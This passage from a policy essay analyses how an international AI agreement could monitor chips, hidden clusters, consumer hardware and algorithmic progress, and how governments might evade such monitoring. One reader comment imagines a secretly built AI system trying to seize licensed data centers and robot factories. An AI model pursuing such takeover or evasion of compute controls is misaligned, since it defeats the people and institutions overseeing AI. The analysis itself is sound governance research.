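Monitors can also search for missing chips without knowing what the building looks like. They count the chips that factories have made, try to trace each one to an owner and look for any left over. Energy efficiency doesn't affect this count, since a chip appears in the sales records whether it draws 700 watts or 70.

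However, each missing chip matters more as chips get faster. If chip speed keeps rising by 1.6× a year, auditors would have to reduce the number of missing chips by more than a third every year to keep missing compute constant. To keep the danger constant, they would have to reduce the number even faster as algorithms improve.

The best public accounts of the world's AI chips are far from complete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It has attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, the building that houses it may not be. The data centers Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones.

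Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. They use this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The real maximum is probably much lower, since a cluster that large would require one owner to have almost all the missing chips in one place.

Smuggling shows how well these accounts work when people try to evade them. American export controls forbid the sale of many advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. So investigators may have found less than half of the smuggled compute, often after it had arrived.

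C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, also found diverted chips in open records. It believes its total is almost certainly too low, because it examined just six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in them. Opaque ownership was a recurring difficulty, since auditors can trace a chip to a trading company and still not know who controls that company.

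These failures may be weak evidence of what a consortium could do. Under export controls, one government's investigators pursue buyers in another country, whose own government has little reason to help. Under an agreement, both governments would have promised to open their records, and auditors would follow new chips from the factory to the building where they are installed. A chip smuggled into China is also not necessarily hidden there, because the Chinese government may know exactly where it is and have no reason to conceal it from its own inspectors. However, a government that wanted to cheat would be better at smuggling than a private dealer.

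Data center owners sometimes disclose their own projects. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes permit documents in which Chinese operators named the restricted chips they intended to use. Officials in Xinjiang also publicized a data center said to match the computing power of about 12,000 H100s, only slightly above the smallest size that satellites could detect. Once an international agreement made such documents incriminating, cheats would presumably stop filing them.

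Auditors also need to know how many chips there should be. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes that question as unanswered for China and estimates the total in two ways, by adding up the chips China could have acquired and by working out how many its AI models would require. A large gap between the two totals could point to hidden chips or to a poor estimate. This ambiguity is one reason to keep using satellites even where they can't find small sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check because analysts can't rely only on permits and company publications.

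### People who know

Whistleblowers, spies and interviews could reveal an ordinary-looking site that holds unregistered chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces.

Better chips reduce the number of people needed to install and maintain a given amount of compute. They have less effect on the number of researchers needed, because developing a new AI system takes much the same expertise however much power the chips use. Informants might therefore still expose a secret research project long after its building had become hard to spot. This risk of exposure would shrink if AI systems took over much of the research.

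The chance that a human source will expose a hidden project also grows over time. A project with a 10% risk of exposure each year would have a 65% risk over ten years. Satellites that can't distinguish a building from its neighbors this year will probably do no better next year, but an employee may decide to report the project at any time. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly risk, so human sources are the hardest means of detection to count on, although they may be the most important below 1,000 H100-equivalents.

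### The covert project in Plan A

Plan A takes for granted that monitors will miss some chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander assumes that China uses the 1.5% of chips that monitors fail to find to build the most dangerous military AI it can. He reports that China would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

The AI Futures Project gave smaller numbers when readers questioned it in the online discussion of its scenario *AI 2040*. It assumes about 500,000 H100-equivalents in the branch with a Chinese covert project, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That is 0.25%, a sixth of Alexander's share.

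The figures probably differ because 1.5% is close to the worst case. In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That 80% range includes 0.25%. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident that "at least" 98.5% of China's chips were under inspection. His percentage may also have a different base, since he applies it to all existing chips in one passage and to China's chips in another.

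The difference matters because 1.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents is 3 million, enough for a project six times as large as the one in the story.

With chips made in 2029, even the smaller project would draw roughly 290 megawatts, far above the detection floor if it occupied one site. Keeping every site below 10 megawatts would require about 30 sites, or more if many of the chips were older. If each site had an independent 5% risk of exposure in a year, monitors would have an almost 80% chance of discovering at least one that year, and one discovery might be enough to establish that China was cheating. The authors also think monitors would very likely find a project of this size, but they are less sure of this than of the rest of their answer.

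#### Why it would take a decade

One reader was baffled that the covert project in the scenario takes until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, even though the deal requires companies to publish their research. Without the deal, developers would get there about a year after the point where it stops them. The authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it. Unrestricted developers would use about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents for AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has.

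A simple calculation shows what this answer depends on. Suppose that superintelligence requires as much work as 100 million H100-equivalents could do in one year with the methods available when the deal begins. The covert project's chips never increase in number or speed, but better methods make each operation more productive. If methods improve by a factor of a each year, the project finishes after T years, where

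(a^T − 1) / ln(a) = 100 million / covert H100-equivalents

| Improvement in methods per year | Time needed with 500,000 H100-equivalents | Time needed with 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 33 years |
| 1.5× | 11 years | 7 years |
| 2× | 7 years | 5 years |
| 3× | 5 years | 3 years |

This is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model. It ignores the shortage of staff and treats any operation as a substitute for any other. But it suggests that "more than a decade" is plausible only if methods improve much more slowly than they have in recent years, by about 1.6× a year or less. Plan A is meant to slow that improvement. It relies mainly on additional compute, instead of better algorithms, to make AI more capable, partly because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. If that effort failed, the safe period could be half as long.

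The calculation also assumes that no single discovery changes the amount of work required. Another reader thought researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. Someone else replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute, which would make such a discovery less useful to a small project. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support that reply for past progress, but they don't rule out a different kind of algorithm in the future.

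Wear might slow the covert project. A critic of Plan A thought that most chips fail after about five years of use. If this is right, the hidden stock would shrink unless the project got new chips, but a small leak could be enough to replace those that failed. If factories made 100 million H100-equivalents in a year and inspectors lost track of 0.1%, the covert project would gain 100,000, a fifth of its original stock. Because Plan A deliberately expands production, the number of chips leaked would grow each year even if the share lost stayed constant.

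#### What an advantage would be worth

A hidden project's importance also depends on how much compute everyone else has. A co-author of AI Futures Project's scenario wrote that 100,000 hidden chips would give little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, where licensed data centers have vastly more. The same number might be decisive if governments had dismantled the chip industry, because by 2040 the covert project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while nobody else advanced. The co-author added that the outcome in that case was not obvious.

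The critic who raised the problem of wear drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a secretly built system could try to take control of the enormous licensed data centers and robot factories that would already exist under Plan A. In a world with few chips and robots, its owners would first have to build an industry, which other countries would notice and could bomb.

Participants in the discussion also disagreed about whether governments would start a covert project. The critic expected the United States and China to be too afraid of AI to do so. Another participant replied that fear would lead them to agree on a lower ceiling, and each would still gain power by secretly exceeding it.

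The AI Futures Project has said that its estimates remain substantially uncertain, that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that more research could considerably improve the analysis. In the scenario, the two governments grow more confident over time, and by 2040 they are very sure that no covert project exists. Their confidence comes from technologies that engineers have yet to make dependable, such as lie detectors and methods of inspecting AI work without exposing its contents.

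## Would monitoring have to reach ordinary computers?

Monitoring would not have to cover ordinary computers when an agreement began, because phones and home computers are poorly suited to training large AI models. It might have to cover them within about a decade if the consortium kept its capability ceiling fixed while algorithms improved at their recent pace. Supporters of Plan A would avoid inspecting homes by limiting how many powerful consumer chips factories make, or by changing what those chips can do. Neither measure would slow the improvement in algorithms, which is the larger part of the problem.

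### The case for leaving home computers alone

After the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, several critics said its chip rules would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander answered them on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He has a stake in the dispute, since he wrote some of Plan A's text and, according to *Introducing Plan A*, has recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring equipment.

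Alexander notes that an H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so a $1,000 laptop won't contain one. Someone could try to combine hundreds of smaller chips, but these have little memory and lose time passing data to each other, so each would contribute much less than its rated speed suggests. He cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. He writes that the Chinese government might conceivably enlist that many machines, but not secretly.

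Such a project would become easier to hide if AI made the economy grow so fast that factories produced far more consumer hardware. Under Plan A, if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might therefore cap it, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or both. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. He says nobody would lose a computer they already own or need a license for a new one.

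### Telling AI chips from other chips

Readers of the essay doubted that regulators could keep AI chips and consumer chips separate. One argued that future general-purpose hardware will outperform today's specialised hardware. Under a fixed ceiling, gaming cards could become good enough to breach the limit even if AI chips were still ahead of them.

Others replied that AI chips differ from consumer chips in design, not just in how advanced they are, and that anyone limited to consumer chips would pay perhaps ten times as much to train a model. If algorithms improve by 3× a year, they would make up that difference in only about two years, or about a year and a half if the price of computing also falls by 30% a year.

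Gaming cards are already closer to AI chips than their prices suggest. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, does about a sixth as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100 and has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. About 190,000 of these cards would match the raw speed of the 32,000 H100s in the earlier training example.

AI developers seem willing to pay little to train on such cards. One reader looked into renting out an RTX 4070 to them and found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the electricity would cost. But lawful developers can rent time in data centers, and somebody shut out of those would probably pay more. Another reader pointed out that developers have had little reason to find ways of training on ordinary hardware, but would have one under the regime.

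#### Designing around the definition

Chipmakers would also have a reason to design around any legal definition of an AI chip. A reader described how this could play out:

1. Regulators define a restricted chip by its technical properties.
2. A manufacturer designs a chip that does as much useful work as possible while falling just outside the definition.
3. That chip becomes the cheapest way to train AI without supervision.
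4. Regulators widen the definition, and eventually make it broad enough to cover nearly every programmable chip.

Something like the first three steps has already happened. After American export limits took effect in 2022, Nvidia sold China a version of its A100 with slower links between chips, and the US government tightened the limits the following year. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that it is very hard to write a technical definition that chip designers can't get around. The institute favors keeping the distinction between data-center chips and consumer chips for now, though it notes that some consumer chips can do some of the same work.

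A defender of Plan A replied that officials draw arbitrary lines all the time. American food inspectors tolerate an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four, and enforcing that limit doesn't require a dystopia. He added that regulators could set the limit for chips low enough to leave a margin. The first reader answered that nobody makes money by selling apple butter with more hair in it, whereas a chipmaker could earn a great deal by selling chips just below the limit.

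Regulators could avoid part of this problem by counting total computing speed. MIRI's draft treaty does this by requiring registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A hall with 100 RTX 4090s would exceed the limit, while a home with two would not. The manufacturer's label and design details would matter much less. But if officials lowered the limit threefold each year to keep up with better algorithms, a single RTX 4090 would exceed it after a little over four years.

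#### The same arithmetic

Graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying and adding tables of numbers. Several readers therefore asked what kind of chip "couldn't train AI", since a chip that can't do this arithmetic has little use. One worried that a careless rule would also hamper video editing or research on protein folding.

The reply was that AI uses a narrow range of this arithmetic, and that chips built for AI are recognisable from their specifications. *Article VII* of MIRI's draft treaty says inspectors could restrict the speed of links between chips, the rate of operations, memory speed and numerical precision in registered clusters. It suggests limiting precision specifically to separate AI from other work.

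Such limits are easier to apply to a data center with a declared purpose than to a home computer, which has to do many kinds of work. Many games now use neural networks to sharpen their images, so a gaming chip that was bad at low-precision arithmetic would also be worse at running those games.

### Testing the 5 to 10% estimate

The estimate that someone would need 5 to 10% of the world's devices is for a frontier model on today's hardware. But a consortium with a fixed ceiling would have to prevent a particular capability, which requires less compute every year.

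Suppose the world has eight billion phones and computers, so that the middle of the range is 600 million devices. If the devices don't get any faster and only algorithms improve, the number needed falls as follows:

| Years with a fixed ceiling | Devices needed if algorithms improve 1.6× a year | At 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 million | 600 million | 600 million |
| 3 | 146 million | 22 million | 2.8 million |
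| 5 | 57 million | 2.5 million | 77,000 |
| 10 | 5.5 million | 10,000 | 10 |

The 1.6× column shows roughly what would happen if Plan A slowed algorithmic progress enough for a covert project to need more than a decade. After five years at that rate, a government would need 57 million devices and would struggle to enlist them in secret. At 3× a year, it would need only 2.5 million, and criminals have secretly controlled networks of millions of infected computers.

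The estimate would be more reliable while the consortium was raising its ceiling, because the forbidden systems would then be stronger than today's frontier models and would need more compute. That could offset the improvement in algorithms. In Plan A's scenario, the ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, when the number of devices needed would begin to fall. Gundlach and colleagues' findings also support Alexander, because they suggest that better algorithms have helped small training runs less than large ones.

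On the other hand, someone trying to build a dangerous system would choose good hardware instead of a random sample of the world's phones. By raw speed, 190,000 gaming cards could do the 90-day training run in the earlier example. That is less than 1/2,000 of the number of devices in Plan A's estimate, though the estimate may refer to a larger model and presumably allows for slow phones and connections. After five years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, about 800 of the same cards would have enough raw speed to train an equally capable model.

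These cards use more power than AI chips for the same work. At 450 watts each, 190,000 of them draw about 86 megawatts. One reader said he could accept controls only if they never limited what he could run from an ordinary American wall outlet, which supplies about 1.4 kilowatts continuously. If the cards' energy efficiency improved by 1.34× a year and algorithms by 3×, one outlet could power the 90-day run after about eight years. If algorithms improved by 6× a year, it would take a little over five years. The calculation covers only arithmetic, and memory could delay that point.

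#### What the trigger would miss

Plan A's trigger depends on how much consumer hardware factories produce, but how well people could use that hardware would probably matter more. If production doubles by 2035, a project could gather the same number of new devices by taking half the share. Over the same nine years, algorithms improving by 3× a year would cut the number of devices needed almost 20,000-fold, and even 1.6× a year would cut it about 70-fold. A government that watched only production could therefore act much too late.

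*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes a reply that new designs that need far less compute than frontier models have been rare, and that nobody has explained why they would be more common under Plan A. This reasonably answers fears of a sudden breakthrough, but it doesn't address the table above, which assumes only steady improvement at rates that researchers have already measured.

Existing models may matter too, not only those trained from scratch. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would stop companies from training new models for such release after 2030, but would not search for existing copies. Another critic feared that people could use newly published research to make these old models dangerous. Improving a model can take far less compute than training one, and MIRI's treaty sets a lower compute limit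 for improvements. If an improvement took 1% of the original run's compute, about 1,900 gaming cards could do it in 90 days, even without progress in algorithms.

### Training over the internet

In decentralized training, computers in many places work on one model over ordinary connections. Alexander writes that the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. It used specialised AI chips, not home computers.

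If a frontier run takes 10²⁶ operations, 0.1% is 10²³. That is ten times the amount that MIRI's treaty would allow without a report. It is also enough, at 3× a year, to match one of today's frontier models after about six years, even if decentralized runs never get any larger. Growth in their size would shorten the wait:

| Yearly growth of the largest decentralized run | Years until it could match today's frontier models |
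|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| 2× | 3.9 |
| 5× | 2.6 |
| 20× | 1.7 |

Catching up with frontier runs would be harder, because they are growing too. To close a thousandfold gap in five years, decentralized runs would need an annual growth factor about four times that of frontier runs. But this would offer little reassurance to a consortium with a fixed ceiling, since decentralized runs would only have to reach that ceiling.

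#### Slow connections and small memories

Home computers are bad at training mainly because they can't exchange data quickly. Machines training a model with a trillion weights must regularly share two terabytes of corrections, as in the earlier data-center example. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take more than nine days to send them once.

Developers can reduce this traffic by letting each machine train alone for several hundred steps before sharing anything, and by using fewer bits for each number it sends. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, the machines share corrections every 500 steps, and each correction takes 4 bits. Each machine would upload half a terabyte 200 times, which would take about 15 months in total. For a model with 100 billion weights, the uploads would take about six and a half weeks. Fiber connections would be many times faster.

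Memory is then the tighter limit. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a card with 24 gigabytes can train a model of up to about 1.5 billion weights by itself. People could divide a larger model among many cards, but the cards would have to exchange data within each step, which puts much greater demands on their connections. Memory and connections would both matter less if developers learned to get the same capability from smaller models.

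These limits make a network of small unregistered sites, each with several AI chips and a fast connection, a more realistic threat than a network of phones. MIRI's treaty would count networked chips as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the chips were working together. Satellites and electricity records would not help much, because a gaming card training an AI model at 450 watts draws no more power than one running a demanding game.

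One reader of Alexander's essay thought a large coordinated run would be noticeable in other ways. This seems likely if thousands of volunteers took part, since one of them might talk, but less certain if a single organisation controlled all the sites. An earlier critic of chip monitoring expected governments to respond to such methods with more intrusive monitoring, and doubted they would choose the version that best protected privacy.

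### Capping production or changing the chips

Under cap-and-trade, a government limits the total amount of a good that companies may produce and issues tradable permits. Plan A would already use this system for robots and AI compute, whose production could quadruple each year. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* gives the American limits for 2032 as 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, with permits costing on the order of $200,000 per robot. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised a podcast about the scenario, write that revenue from the compute permits funds a dividend to citizens.

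Governments could extend the system to consumer chips. Manufacturers would need permits for ordinary chips but could sell unlimited numbers of chips redesigned so they could not train AI. Buyers would notice a higher price, which Alexander compares to a tax. According to the review, the robot cap would probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had. The two governments would also argue about what counts as a robot. A cap on consumer chips would probably raise similar disputes over how to set the limits and what to count.

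Readers disagreed about how much this would affect home users. One wrote that her husband already could not buy a new computer and would now never be able to buy a useful one. Another thought the only effect would be that gamers would have to wait a little longer for perfectly realistic graphics.

A cap would limit the world's total stock of chips but not how many one buyer could collect. It would therefore work reasonably well against a project that needed 5% of all devices, but it would do little against one that needed 800 gaming cards unless dealers also recorded who bought them.

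#### What a redesign could do

Engineers could make consumer chips worse at training without affecting most owners. Slowing the links between chips would probably do the least harm, because a game usually runs on a single card. People could still train small models on one card, or larger ones by the slow methods described above. Limits on memory or low-precision arithmetic would be more effective, but would make the chips worse at graphics and at running AI programs.

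Alternatively, a chip could be designed to detect AI training and slow itself down. In 2021, Nvidia sold gaming cards that slowed down when they detected the mining of a popular cryptocurrency. In little over a year, miners had software that restored full speed. AI training would be harder to detect because it is a broader category than mining one currency, and a developer could disguise it as other work.

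The readers most opposed to redesigned chips objected to losing control of their own machines. One said he had chosen Linux and avoided Nvidia cards so that no company could decide what his computer was allowed to do. Another thought a redesigned computer would either be unable to do mathematics or contain a surveillance device that shut it down when its owner seemed to be training AI. Plan A's defenders replied that manufacturers could leave out features that mainly help AI, so the chips would not have to monitor anyone. Slower links would require no monitoring, but the more a redesign relied on leaving features out, the more of a computer's ordinary uses it would impair.

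One participant asked why anybody should care what a few hobbyists hate if AI endangers the whole species. That is a reason to accept the burden, but as another reader pointed out, it doesn't support Alexander's claim that the burden is small.

### The dispute over a surveillance state

Alexander compares Plan A's rules with the American rules for controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make these drugs register with the government and admit inspectors. Pharmacies do the same and record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can read. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says the system causes extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people who don't make or sell drugs hardly notice the rules.

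He expects chips to be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile to the 95th among American industries in how much regulation annoys its workers.

The comparison is fair for chip factories and data centers, where Plan A would start, but less reassuring for consumer hardware. The pharmacy database records individual patients, so an equivalent system for gaming cards would be a register of people who own powerful computers. Alexander avoids this by proposing a tax and redesigned chips instead of licenses, but his answer works only if those measures are enough.

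Alexander also argues that much of the surveillance people fear already exists. In January 2026 the Trump administration adopted rules that require chipmakers to check the identities of their customers and their customers' customers, and to have outside laboratories test the chips. He had not heard Plan A's critics object to these rules. He adds that OpenAI staff had debated whether to warn police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada, whereas Plan A would stop companies from keeping records of consumers' conversations. One reader replied that existing surveillance was also bad and did not justify adding more.

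#### Power over the data centers

Séb Krier, a policy specialist who has worked for the British government, criticized Plan A for a different reason, arguing that it would give the state the structures it needs for repression, including network taps in data centers and the power to shut down most training compute. In his view, the verification system could detect countries that broke the agreement but would not prevent governments from abusing it.

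In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answered that the American government can already look inside data centers. The president can also take control of a company's production under the Defense Production Act or block its sales with export controls. The taps would let foreign governments and the public see what only the American government can see now. In an exchange about *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan said surveillance could be worse without an agreement, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it.

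This reply is more persuasive about secrecy than about abuse. A government with the legal power to inspect a data center still has to send people and perhaps face a court. Monitoring equipment that is always running makes inspection easier and more routine. Foreign inspectors might expose an American violation of the agreement, but they would have little reason to protect American citizens from their own government.

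#### Why uranium is a poor comparison

Before Plan A appeared, a specialist who had advised the American government on chip export controls objected more generally that strict controls on AI chips would intrude on everyone who uses them, because the chips have countless lawful uses. Supporters of strict controls often compare the chips with uranium. But in large quantities, non-depleted uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and governments can control it without watching anyone who uses the electricity.

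The adviser had spent months looking for a technical way to identify or prevent only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. He supported some export controls and customer checks, but thought that strict control of the world's compute could help a government make itself permanently authoritarian. He thought that risk was probably greater than the one the controls were meant to prevent.

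Researchers are testing network taps that might distinguish forbidden training from other work at a data center without exposing customers' data. Such tools would be much harder to use in homes, where a computer's owner could open, replace or disconnect them. To detect this, inspectors would have to enter the home or require the computer to report on itself.

Neither MIRI nor Alexander proposes monitoring ordinary computers. Alexander supports a kind of agreement that assumes the two governments distrust each other. That kind of agreement would stop working once university-grade hardware could train a dangerous AI, so it would have to achieve its purpose before home computers could do the same.

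## Could the consortium slow the improvement, or finish before it matters?

The consortium could slow the improvement of chips fairly reliably, because few factories make advanced ones, but chips are the smaller part of the problem. Slowing algorithmic progress would help much more, but nobody has a tested way to do that without monitoring researchers as well as machines. Finishing within a decade or two is a reasonable aim if algorithmic progress has already slowed a lot. At recent rates, ten years would probably be too long to hold the capability ceiling still.

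### Stopping the improvement of chips

In an online debate about whether limits on AI must end in a surveillance state, one participant argued that governments could stop making better transistors instead of monitoring everybody's computer. They would face that choice only if Moore's law, the long trend toward smaller and cheaper transistors, ever forced it, which the participant thought was more than 100 years away.

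Others objected that the estimate left out improvements in algorithms. One expected that in 10 to 15 years people could train models beyond today's frontier on equipment that hardly counted as a data center. The participant agreed that this would be possible if algorithms kept improving at their current speed, but thought governments could stop that improvement too.

Governments could freeze chip technology by forbidding factories to adopt new manufacturing processes and halting sales of more advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would have to watch the factories and the few firms that equip them, which is one of the easiest monitoring jobs in any of the proposals. But the freeze would only slightly slow the rate at which the smallest dangerous site shrinks. If algorithms improved by 3× a year, the 56-megawatt site in the earlier example would shrink to 54 kilowatts in 6.3 years instead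 of five.

For hidden AI chips, a freeze might add nothing, since inspectors would already track new AI chips from the factory under either Plan A or MIRI's treaty. It would matter mostly for consumer hardware, which inspectors would not track.

Consumers would also bear much of the cost. If the price of computing would otherwise fall by 30% a year, a complete freeze would leave it about six times as high after five years and 35 times as high after ten. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that some ways to slow technological progress are cheap, but that stopping it entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown.

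A government would have a strong reason to cheat on the freeze, because it would gain better weapons and products as well as better AI. But cheating would be hard to hide, because it would require a large factory and specialised machines from a handful of suppliers. If the freeze fails, it will more likely be because a government decides it is giving up too much and leaves openly.

#### Dismantling the factories

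One critic of Plan A would go further than a freeze and have governments destroy many existing AI chips, the most advanced factories, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines along with the equipment for making them. Governments would also disperse the engineering teams. The critic estimated that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would then take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement if it failed.

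The critic guessed that the financial loss would be at most twice what Plan A would cause, since any serious slowdown would make technology shares crash. Another participant thought the loss would be much larger, because investors could expect a pause to end but couldn't expect a demolished industry to return quickly.

Dismantling chips would reduce the number of people who could assemble a dangerous site. It would not stop such a site from shrinking, because researchers could still improve algorithms on the remaining chips. A co-author of Plan A thought dismantling might be as good as the plan itself, but worried that a hidden project would matter more if there were few other chips.

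### Slowing algorithms

In the earlier example, a developer needs 32,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. The next table shows how long it would be until much smaller clusters could train an equally capable model if a consortium slowed algorithmic progress from its current 3× a year. Speeds are on a logarithmic scale, so half speed means two years bring the improvement that one year brings now.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Improvement per year | Years until 1,000 H100-equivalents are enough | Years until 16 are enough |
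|---|---|---|---|
| Recent speed | 3× | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| Half | 1.7× | 6.3 | 14 |
| One sixth | 1.2× | 19 | 42 |
| One tenth | 1.1× | 32 | 69 |

Slowing algorithmic progress to a tenth of its speed would delay the problem for most of a lifetime. The proposals differ in how they would slow it, and it is uncertain whether any of them could slow it that much.

#### Plan A's published research

Under Plan A, most of the improvement would come from more compute. Companies would keep their models' weights but publish their research. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project considers better algorithms the main advantage one AI company has over another. If competitors could immediately copy every discovery, companies would have less reason to fund research.

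Critics doubted that publication would slow research much. Scientists like to publish, and companies that let them find it easier to hire good ones. Google published the transformer design, and its competitors built on it. One of Plan A's authors conceded on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

Regulators would slow the improvement by reading published research and banning methods they considered dangerous. The AI Futures Project gives an example set in 2031, when a Chinese company reports progress on continual learning, in which a model learns new skills while in use. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because safety checks before release would reveal little about what the model could do afterwards. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries.

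One critic objected that this was not a procedure for settling disputes, and that governments would hesitate to sign an agreement without one. An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design, but still thought that openness with case-by-case bargaining would be much better than the current situation.

Another critic expected ordinary bureaucracy to defeat the scheme. In the critic's example, an Indian company publishes a vague account of a new training method, and an American agency with 200 employees takes weeks to ask about it. By then, other companies have copied the method. The critic doubted that governments could slow progress by more than a factor of two this way.

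Even halving the speed would help, because 16 H100-equivalents would then be enough after 14 years instead of seven. But by the simple calculation used earlier, Plan A's covert project would then reach superintelligence in about nine years, somewhat sooner than the "north of a decade" Alexander relies on.

Besides the chips, monitors would have to examine the research done on licensed computers and the methods used to build each new model. Because hidden sites could also use published results, Plan A would steer companies toward improvements that are hard to reuse in a small project, such as methods that help only in very large runs, software written for particular chips, or huge collections of training tasks. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that many past improvements helped only in very large runs.

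#### MIRI's ban on research

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. A training method that let scattered computers cooperate over slow connections could fall under the second ban even if it made no model more capable. They describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted. They accept that the treaty as a whole creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course creates more.

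Chip inspections alone can't enforce such a ban. Useful experiments can take less than an hour on one H100, as shown earlier, and some ideas can be worked out on a whiteboard. Enforcement would depend on watching people by tracking publications, hiring and funding, and by using informants.

Supporters of research bans point to nuclear weapons. The participant who proposed stopping Moore's law thought the world had heavily curtailed research into cheaper ways of making them, with little intrusion on the public. A respondent answered by citing laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that scientists began exploring in the 1970s. The authorities would investigate anyone building an enrichment plant in a basement, but physicists can freely invent and publish the new lasers that such a plant might use. A book from the 1980s listed promising directions for the research without mentioning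 weapons.

The two then largely agreed that, under a comparable rule for AI, the authorities would leave general computer science alone but step in if someone tried to publish a method that doubled training efficiency. The participant was about 85% confident that stopping large-scale investment would be enough, because independent researchers would not get far by themselves.

Another commenter expected the rule to suppress impressive products and demonstrations more than the underlying research. If so, algorithms could improve without anyone outside a small field noticing, and officials would have less warning that smaller sites had become dangerous. There is little evidence either way, because no government has tried to suppress a branch of computer science with so many commercial uses.

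#### Restricting compute and letting algorithms advance

Some researchers would slow AI progress mainly by limiting the supply of chips. Governments would hold down the amount of compute in the world but leave researchers free to improve algorithms. Algorithms would improve more slowly because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. One supporter thought limiting compute could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

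In *Plan A*, a list of open questions that appeared the day after the scenario, the AI Futures Project says that a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. It estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would be about six times slower (80% range: 3.5 to 8). If the same ratio held for ordinary research, algorithms would improve at the speed in the third row of the table. That assumption is optimistic while people still do most of the research, because they can partly make up for missing experiments by thinking.

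Tom Davidson argues for this approach in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He would ban new compute and new chip factories at first, and raise capabilities slowly through software. If that proved dangerous, governments could switch to adding compute. Switching from adding compute to improving software would mean destroying data centers that people depended on.

Monitors would have less to watch, mainly chips and factories. As shown earlier, the smallest dangerous site would need the same amount of compute as long as the ceiling rose as fast as algorithms improved, and less once the ceiling stopped rising. Davidson admits that software leaks more easily than hardware. He suggests improving security, favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, and tailoring software so closely to licensed chips that it would run badly on others.

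#### Plan S

Plan S is the AI Futures Project's name for an indefinite halt to all progress in frontier AI, meant to last at least a few years. Its versions differ on what must happen before progress resumes, such as the development of reliable lie detectors, advances in making AI safe, or the arrival of people with enhanced intelligence. In the version that *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

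According to the review, a ban and a taboo would probably not be enough. It predicts that a tenfold slowdown would require massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance, because the boundary between permitted and forbidden research would be much less clear than it is for cloning. It also suggests that governments might have only a short time to act, after AI became good enough to enforce the ban and before it was too late for a ban to help.

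A strong taboo could plausibly prevent much of the banned research, since few talented people would enter a disgraced field and few investors would pay them. But a taboo depends on people continuing to believe in the danger, so it would be most fragile after a long and uneventful halt.

| Proposal | Monitors must watch | What happens to the smallest dangerous site |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen chip technology | Factories and their suppliers | Shrinks about a fifth more slowly |
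| Plan A | Chips, and research on licensed computers | Stays large while the ceiling rises quickly, then shrinks, perhaps at half the recent speed |
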